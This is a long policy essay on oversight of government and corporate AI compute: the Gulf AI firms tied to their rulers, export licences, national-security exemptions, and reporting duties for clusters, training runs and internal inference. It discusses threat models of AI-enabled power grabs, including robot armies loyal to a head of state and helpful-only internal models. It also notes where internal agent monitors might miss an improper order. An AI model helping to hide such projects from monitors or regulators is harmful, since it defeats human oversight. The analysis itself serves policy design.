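In the Gulf, the same people often run both the AI companies and the state. Saudi Arabia's crown prince and prime minister, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs Humain, an AI company that the country's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the country's main AI company. To refuse a government order, a manager at either company would have to defy their own chair.

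The US government is the party most able to refuse these companies chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed each of them to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 88,000 H100s, if they met security and reporting conditions. But Washington mainly wanted to keep the technology from rivals such as China. A ruler who used the chips to watch political opponents at home might not break any of the conditions.

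### Computing that governments buy as a service

A government can probably get more compute by buying a service than by building machines. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had about 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio, Amazon's plan would provide:

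1.3 × 920,000 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

That is about as much as Anthropic was using for all purposes in December 2025, and nearly five times as much as Solstice would have. Some of the capacity will be used for ordinary computing. Pilz and colleagues would count all of it as private because Amazon owns it, so their 15% does not measure how much compute governments rent.

Governments also buy access to finished models. The Pentagon's internal AI portal has offered Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT since August 2026, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

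A company that sells a service can withdraw it. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military intelligence unit's services after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had always known who the customer was, but it learned what the unit was doing from journalists, because it does not read customers' files. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to another provider.

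Refusing one's own government is riskier. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Other developers continued to supply the Pentagon.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers to guard against secret loyalties. This also makes a refusal by any one provider less effective, because officials can turn to a competitor. A refusal would work best if all the providers had the same limits in their contracts.

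A provider's staff may also know very little about secret work. On a classified network, only employees with security clearances can see how the government uses the machines, and they are allowed to report concerns only through official channels.

### "Sovereign" data centres with foreign operators

Many governments describe data centres on their territory as sovereign even when foreign firms run them. Nvidia planned to have 120,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, in Britain by the end of 2026. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* describes this as a boost to the country's sovereign compute capacity. Nvidia's partners include the American companies Microsoft and CoreWeave and the British company Nscale. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the British government paid for, has about 5,400 chips of the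 H100's generation.

In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 and would power about 180,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing capacity to power.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how common foreign operators are. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, then checked the sources themselves. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States. They recorded the nationality of each project's operator, defined as the company that ran the site or provided its cloud service. Few projects had public chip counts, so the researchers used investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a rough measure of capacity.

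| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, because they run the expensive ones. If the projects without a known operator are left out, the American share of investment rises to 75%. Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's capacity the US government could claim some legal authority over. They took an industry estimate that 54% is in the United States and added 48% of the rest:

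0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%

The 54% figure is very rough. It comes from a survey of large data centres of all kinds, including those that do little AI work. Chinese projects are probably missing from the dataset, which would make the American share too high. Data collection also ended in 2024, before companies announced the British and Emirati projects. The companies counted as operators by default include Equinix, which mainly rents out space for other companies' machines and may not control the chips inside.

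The legal claim rests on the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data from an American provider even if it stores the data in another country. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control. The host country also has a claim, and the outcome depends on what each government can enforce and whether the company cooperates.

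A foreign operator is a fairly good check on the host government. A British minister who wanted to misuse a cluster that Microsoft runs would need help from Microsoft, which could refuse or alert Washington. The police could seize the building, but the minister would then have to find people able to run the cluster. A foreign operator gives much less protection against its own government. An American president who pressured Microsoft could affect its data centres in Britain as well as those in Virginia.

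### Where export controls give leverage

Most governments that want advanced AI chips have to import them. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose hardware they could identify. The US government can therefore attach conditions to a licence, as it did for Humain and G42, and withhold the next shipment if the buyer breaks them. The threat works best while the buyer is still expanding, since the chips it already has will keep running.

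China depends on American chips less than most countries. Sunway OceanLight already used Chinese processors in 2021, and Huawei now sells AI chips in quantity. The United States and its allies restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, which limits how many chips Chinese factories can produce. But a Chinese ministry needs no American licence to buy Chinese chips, so the United States can't use a licence to attach conditions to the sale. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments were still in dispute over AI chips and export controls when their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

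American export controls restrict a federal agency that installs chips in the United States no more than they restrict an American company. The Commerce Department writes the rules, and the president can dismiss its secretary at any time.

### National-security exclusions

Laws on AI often exempt the uses that would matter most in a coup. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it includes a model that a private company builds solely for a defence ministry. The Act still applies to systems that also have civilian uses.

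Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. In the United States, the White House's 2025 rules for federal agencies' use of AI do not cover national security systems, which include military command and intelligence networks.

Governments have good reasons for these exemptions. A public register of military AI systems would help an enemy plan an attack, and EU countries have never given the Union control over their national security. But an army of robots loyal to the head of state, the scenario that worries Forethought most, would also be exempt from the AI Act as a military system. Only the country's own military law and oversight could apply to it.

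A law could exempt a defence ministry from public reporting and still require it to report its large training runs in secret to a parliamentary committee. The AI Act leaves that choice to each member state.

### When the regulator is the actor of concern

Reporting rules usually require companies to tell the government about their compute. This makes sense if the danger is a company, since the government can investigate and stop it. But if the danger is the head of state, the reports go to that same person or to officials that person can dismiss.

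The reports could even help a president take control of compute, because a list of the country's largest clusters, with their locations and owners, would show which companies to take over or pressure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also lets a president require companies to put government contracts ahead of other customers. A president who knew where the compute was could try to claim it on grounds of national defence.

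This is a stronger reason to be careful about who receives the reports and how detailed they are than to have no reports at all. Satellite images and company filings already reveal the largest sites, so a president would learn little from a list of addresses. Details of which models a company is training, and what they can do, would be more useful to someone planning to take power. Without reports, though, a government would find it harder to discover that a company was planning a similar attempt. Sending the reports to several bodies at once would reduce the danger, because no single official could keep them from the others.

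### Legislatures, courts and inspectors general

Forethought recommends giving legislatures their own technical experts, so they do not have to rely on what the executive tells them. Legislatures also control public money, so a government usually has to ask them before it buys a very large computer. In July 2026 members of Congress questioned the Pentagon's leasing of land on military bases to data-centre companies, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

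In November the US Army also offered to lease land at nine bases to developers who would build data centres and power plants for them, as Wilkins reports in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (2026). These are commercial projects, and the army may never use most of the compute. But they could weaken the budget as a check, because Congress has fewer chances to vote against a project if private investors pay for the buildings and chips, as Argonne also hopes they will. A legislature can also fail to act because the head of state's party controls it.

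Courts can order a government to stop, but only if someone brings a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the people who sued could not show that it was likely to affect them. Someone challenging a secret training run would have the same problem. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue over the Pentagon's label because the government had acted against it openly.

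Judges could instead approve certain uses of state compute in advance. The United States has had a special court for intelligence surveillance since 1978. Its judges review applications in secret and usually hear only from the government. Judges in a similar court for AI would need their own technical advisers to test officials' claims.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, are better placed to discover misuse because they have security clearances and can examine an agency's records, including logs of who used a machine and for how long. But they are easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national-security grounds, although Congress must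 be told.

Forethought argues that no single person can abolish certain safeguards, including government oversight. The experience of the inspectors general suggests that this depends on who appoints the overseers. A president would find it harder to dismantle a body that answers to the legislature than one inside the executive.

### Other governments

Foreign governments are the only overseers that a head of state cannot dismiss, and even the United States depends on a few other countries for its chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could threaten to restrict exports if an American president began using AI to take power. But they might hesitate, because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and the Netherlands is a fellow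 member of NATO. Export restrictions would also not affect the chips already in American data centres.

Foreign intelligence services can also count buildings and estimate power use, and may learn more from spies. But they are likely to look mainly for threats to their own countries and to keep what they find to themselves. Other governments would be a dependable check only if states agreed to tell one another how much compute they have and accepted some way of verifying it.

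### The international declarations of 2026

Several governments made joint promises about AI in late 2026, but none of the published commitments requires a state to declare its compute.

The broadest agreement is the Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The governments include France, Britain, Canada, Japan and Bahrain, but not the United States or China. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to common methods for evaluating advanced models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers agree to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

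The declaration treats governments as policy makers and gives them no specific duties as owners or users of AI. Its most useful promise for state compute is that governments will offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers with reasonable concerns about "systemic risks". This could cover an official who sees a ministry misusing its compute. But the declaration does not mention classified information, where such an official would need the most protection.

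The talks between the United States and China have been about avoiding accidents. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they will also speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel could help the two governments avoid a war over a malfunction, but it would not give either one a regular count of the other's chips.

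In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement might lower the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it would do little to prevent a coup, because a head of state giving orders to a loyal robot army would also be a human involved in the decision.

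## Requiring owners to report clusters and training runs

A reporting duty doesn't depend on there being a customer, because it can apply to anyone who has a large amount of compute or uses it for a large training run, however they obtained the compute. Google would have to report its biggest clusters even though it designs its own chips, and the duty would also cover a large DeepMind training run for which nobody had rented compute.

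An owner's report does less than a customer check in one respect, because there is no supplier who can refuse to provide the compute. The report gives the government a list of places to look. If it arrives before training starts, it also gives the government some time to ask questions or intervene.

Clusters and training runs are both worth reporting. Large sites are hard to hide, so a register of clusters would show fairly reliably what each owner could do. Reports on training runs are harder to check, but they would give some information about what owners are doing with their compute.

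### The duties in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on both computing clusters and training runs (Federal Register, 2023).

The first applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company had to report any training under way or planned, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

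The second duty applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Because possession was enough, the duty covered owners who had designed the chips, bought them years earlier or never rented them out.

Commerce was to set the thresholds and update them regularly. Until it did, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters that were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

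At the H100's 16-bit speed, the cluster threshold works out at:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 8-bit precision, the figure halves to about 50,000 H100s. The order did not say which precision to use, so an owner with 70,000 H100s could have argued that the duty to report did not apply. Around 20,000 of Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips would reach the threshold at 8-bit precision.

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days:

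10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds

Smaller clusters can do the same work more slowly. The 32,000 H100s that would need 90 days fall below the cluster threshold at either precision, so their owner would not have had to report them, though the developer would have had to report the model. The single-building condition was a greater weakness, because an owner with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centres could have counted them at 16-bit precision and reported neither site.

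### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024 Commerce sent a one-off compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September BIS proposed making the reporting regular.

BIS would have applied the rule to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres could qualify as companies. BIS did not specify in the text whether federal agencies had to report their own machines, so it is doubtful that the rule could have been used to monitor state compute.

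Suppose the rule had been in force and DeepMind had planned to start a training run of 10²⁶ operations in August. Google would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered everything planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and Google would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any follow-up. Once it had nothing more to report, Google would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

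The six-month look-ahead is the most useful part of this design because a quarterly report covering only past activity could reach the government after a 90-day run had finished.

The questions would have covered the same subjects as the order, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have added others, including any risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". That would have allowed it to ask a developer whether its chief executive could change a model's training without anyone else's approval, which is close to what worries Forethought. BIS seems to have had other dangers in mind. It wanted to know whether the defence industry could rely on the models, and when it announced the proposal it named "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" as the likely misusers.

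BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, dropping the single-building condition and raising the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It specified that owners should count operations "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some calculations involving zeros, and manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume it, which can double the stated peak. The proposal still didn't name a precision, though the words "theoretical maximum" suggest the faster 8-bit figure, which would put the threshold at about 50,000 H100s.

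Another change could have created a loophole. Biden's order counted the operations used to train a model, while the proposed rule referred to a "training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer might use 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and the same number for later reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. The model would exceed the order's threshold, but the developer could claim to have carried out two smaller runs. BIS defined training to include both stages but did not say whether their operations should be added together.

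### What became of the rule

The Biden administration left office without publishing a final version of the rule, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the policy group ARI. When President Trump revoked the order behind it, he also froze pending rules. A second order, published in the Federal Register, told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not final, and there is no sign that BIS has revived it.

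Federal policy has since relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials will choose these models using a classified test of their hacking ability. The agency warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The order does not require owners of large clusters to declare them.

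The 2024 rule was easy to abandon partly because it depended on a president's reading of an old law, the Defense Production Act. BIS based the rule on section 705, which lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that BIS was using an emergency law outside an emergency, for purposes not directly related to defence production.

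Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, still thought the rule was probably lawful. Section 705 is broadly worded, and Congress has extended the meaning of "national defense" to cover critical infrastructure and homeland security. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for other civilian purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. But Bullock acknowledged that agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, and that a permanent reporting system was new. A statute explicitly requiring the reports would settle this dispute and be harder for the next president to cancel.

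### Laws in Europe and three American states

The reports that laws now require from AI developers mostly cover models and safety measures. The table compares the European Union's AI Act with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Law | Trigger | Covers self-supplied developers? | Is compute reported? | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Training compute, but no list of clusters | European Commission |
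| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Yes | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Yes | Apparently not | State authorities |

The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the lowest. About 3,200 H100s could reach it in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. A model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can persuade the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, the notice should often come before the training ends. Developers must also record how much compute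 they used and tell the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since August 2025.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. Its $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliated companies, so Google's revenue counts towards DeepMind's total. Large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

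California has no register of the developers it regulates, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), so the state has to work out for itself who has trained a large enough model. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register, but Kwon and Casper note that this identifies the developers and not the systems they run internally. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

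The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits could be particularly useful at a company that runs on its own compute, because no outside provider has records of how the chips were used.

All four laws cover developers that own their compute, because the duties depend on the model or its developer, regardless of who owns the chips. In this respect the laws go further than any customer check, but they do much less to reveal where the compute is. A company with half a million H100s and no model above the threshold would have nothing to report under the California law, even though it could start training such a model within days or run a very large number of copies of another developer's model.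 The laws also differ in how they treat models that a company uses only internally, and their treatment is sometimes unclear.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would create federal duties for developers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The broadest proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June. The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

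That freeze could suspend much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft focuses on frontier developers and leaves out most companies that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

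Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that in July Obernolte introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft. The bill, called the FRONTIER Act, would set requirements according to the developer's size. The sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model descriptions, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. These duties all concern developers and their models, and they do not include a register of clusters.

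Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Commerce would decide which models to cover and would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

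Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. One would require advanced developers to meet transparency rules, report incidents and undergo outside audits. This description matches the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

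### Do training thresholds still pick out the right models?

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. Both problems can grow over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute and cheaper chips let more developers cross any fixed threshold.

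Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued for three years after Biden's order, a developer could match a model of 10²⁶ operations with far fewer:

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations

Such a model would fall below even the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and progress on particular skills can be faster or slower, but a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

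Growth in computing power has the opposite effect. When BIS published its proposal, it thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that almost no existing model had used 10²⁶ operations. By December 2025, even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's comparison, could have performed 10²⁶ operations in less than five days if it had linked all its chips and run them at 40% of their peak. The threshold may soon cover a good deal of ordinary work as well as the most advanced models.

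The obvious remedy is to update the thresholds regularly. Biden's order told Commerce to do this, and the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. But it is hard to know whether to raise or lower a threshold. Lowering it catches efficient models but adds many harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Lawmakers can also combine compute with another test, as California does with revenue. That spares small open-source projects most of the compliance work, but a well-funded start-up with no product to sell would also escape the heavier duties.

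Another option is to test what models can do, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking. Capability is closer to what regulators care about, but no one can test a model until it is built, whereas a developer can calculate its planned compute months in advance. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding when to start asking questions than for measuring how dangerous a model is.

Thresholds for clusters have aged better because they are based on how much computation an owner's machines can do, and better algorithms make that capacity more valuable. But as chips improve, more clusters will exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, and a regulator would eventually receive more reports than it could handle. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the threshold to the largest existing systems, as Pilz and colleagues did when choosing supercomputers for their dataset. A relative threshold would also suit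 the concern about power grabs, because that danger depends largely on how much more compute one group has than everyone else.

### Trade secrets and the cost of reporting

A competitor would learn a great deal about a developer's plans from six months' notice of a training run. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, although its draft had companies send their first notices by email.

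The Defense Production Act offers some protection by barring officials from publishing what they collect under section 705, but it gives the president wide discretion to lift the bar by deciding that withholding the information would harm the national defence. A central store of secrets also attracts spies, who could steal them. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about the model details and security data that agencies will gather under Executive Order 14409.

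Bullock found that none of the leading developers objected to compulsory reporting in principle. In its comment on the 2024 rule, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only standardised questions relevant to national security and to restrict how it used the replies. The leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so the rule would have added little to their burden and would have bound their competitors too.

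BIS estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. This is a trivial amount of work for a company spending billions of dollars on chips.

Outsiders can already find the largest sites, so most of the secrets would be in the reports on models. A law could keep the reports on clusters and models separate, and let fewer people read the ones on models.

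### Relying on the owner's word

The most serious objection is that the party under scrutiny supplies the information. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reports from AI companies may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. They criticised both Biden's order and the draft EU AI Act for lacking practical ways to check reports, such as random inspections. A company secretly building an AI system loyal to its chief executive would have a strong reason to leave that system out of its report.

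Regulators may also not know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee developers but can compel it only through oversight. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill that would let officials demand a developer's code, data and weights. But officials would first have to know which companies to investigate. Requiring every owner of a large cluster to report it would ease this problem, because officials could start from a list of the places where frontier training is possible.

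Even if nobody checks the reports, a reporting duty means that a company can no longer legally keep a training run secret and has to lie to the government to hide it. Bullock notes that the 2024 rule carried potential civil and criminal penalties. Engineers and lawyers usually have to help prepare such reports. Some of them would know if a report was false, and they might refuse to take part or tell someone.

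Penalties deter only people who think they may be caught, as American banks' early neglect of their reporting duties showed. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act already allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but BIS proposed to rely on written questions and answers, with no routine inspections. To catch a company that was determined to lie, a regulator would have to use the Section 705 powers and would need outside evidence to compare with the company's reports.

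## Requiring owners to report inference and internal use

A government learns from a report on a training run that a new model is coming. But a power grab would depend on how someone used the model after training. A chief executive who already had an AI system loyal to them could run it for months with no training run to report.

Extra inference can also make up for less training, because a model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it uses more inference. The figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall well below even the European threshold. Ansari found no threshold for inference in the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked order or Britain's emerging code of practice.

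The model might also never leave the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect developers to use their most advanced systems in-house first, and perhaps to keep some there permanently, because a system that speeds up research gives a company a bigger lead if its competitors cannot use it.

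Kwon and Casper add that internal versions of models often have fewer safeguards. Developers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for some of their research. Employees may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, give it access to the company's code, or let it start training runs. A helpful-only model is close to the obedient system that worries Forethought, and the company's managers decide who may use it.

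### How much work models do inside their developers

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. OpenAI announced the result because it was proud of it. If a company had used the same number of agents to look for weaknesses in a government's networks, outsiders might never have heard of the work.

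Everyday internal use is also growing fast. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July internal records, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the answer on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

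On this scale, AI leads a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The exact figure of 26% is somewhat uncertain because Claude models did both the investigating and the grading. The rise since February is probably real, though, because a grader that always scored too high would have inflated the earlier figure too.

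In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions on the company's systems. A monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Anthropic built these monitors to catch agents doing something dangerous, so they might miss an agent that carried out an executive's improper order.

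### Why a training threshold does not suit inference

Lawmakers could try to use the familiar figure of 10²⁶ operations for inference as well. Suppose an owner has a million H100s, a little less than Anthropic was using in December 2025, and they average 30% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The owner would reach the threshold in:

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 330,000 seconds, or just under four days

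All five developers in Epoch AI's comparison would pass the threshold within a week or so. Smaller owners would pass it too, because inference, unlike a training run, has no natural end. If the law counted operations over a year, an owner would need fewer than 11,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶. The government would receive a list of large operators, which it could get more simply from a register of clusters.

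A higher threshold would shorten the list, but the total would still show nothing about any one project. Suppose the same owner sets aside 1% of the fleet, or 10,000 H100s, for a secret purpose. Chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so assume that they average only 10% of their peak. Assume also that the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, a word or piece of a word, which is about right for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, then:

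Operations per copy: 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ per second

Operations available: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 = 10¹⁸ per second

Number of copies: 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹³ = 100,000

Running around the clock, 100,000 copies of an AI model would work as many hours as about 490,000 American workers, yet they would take more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. An owner could honestly report its total compute use every month, and normal changes in customer demand would still hide the project.

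Each of these assumptions could be off by a factor of several. If the model needed ten times as many operations per token, the owner could still run 10,000 copies, as many as the agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each of those agents had been one copy of the smaller model, the 88-hour run would have taken about 3 × 10²² operations on about 1,000 H100s. Even 100 times that many operations would be below the lowest training threshold.

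### What current laws require

Kwon and Casper studied the main American and European laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. Assessments happen at set times, although internal systems change continuously. Regulators also have no independent way to learn what systems a company is running.

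California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the clearest on whether they apply to internal use. Both define deployment as making a model available to someone else, so a developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps to itself. But large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house, and send the state a confidential summary of them every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could describe months of heavy use as research and argue that it never made a decision requiring review. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

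The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper take to include internal deployment in the EU. The Act's exemption for scientific research is narrow and should not cover an AI system that helps build commercial models. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market, but according to the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most models that developers use internally would probably qualify, since they need to be built into systems with tools and connections to the company's computers.

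The timing of assessments is a problem under all of these laws. Nearly 25 projects as long as OpenAI's could run one after another between two quarterly summaries. California and New York also let each developer set its own criteria for which model changes require a new disclosure. A company could connect a model to its internal systems, train it a little more each day, and treat every step as too minor to disclose.

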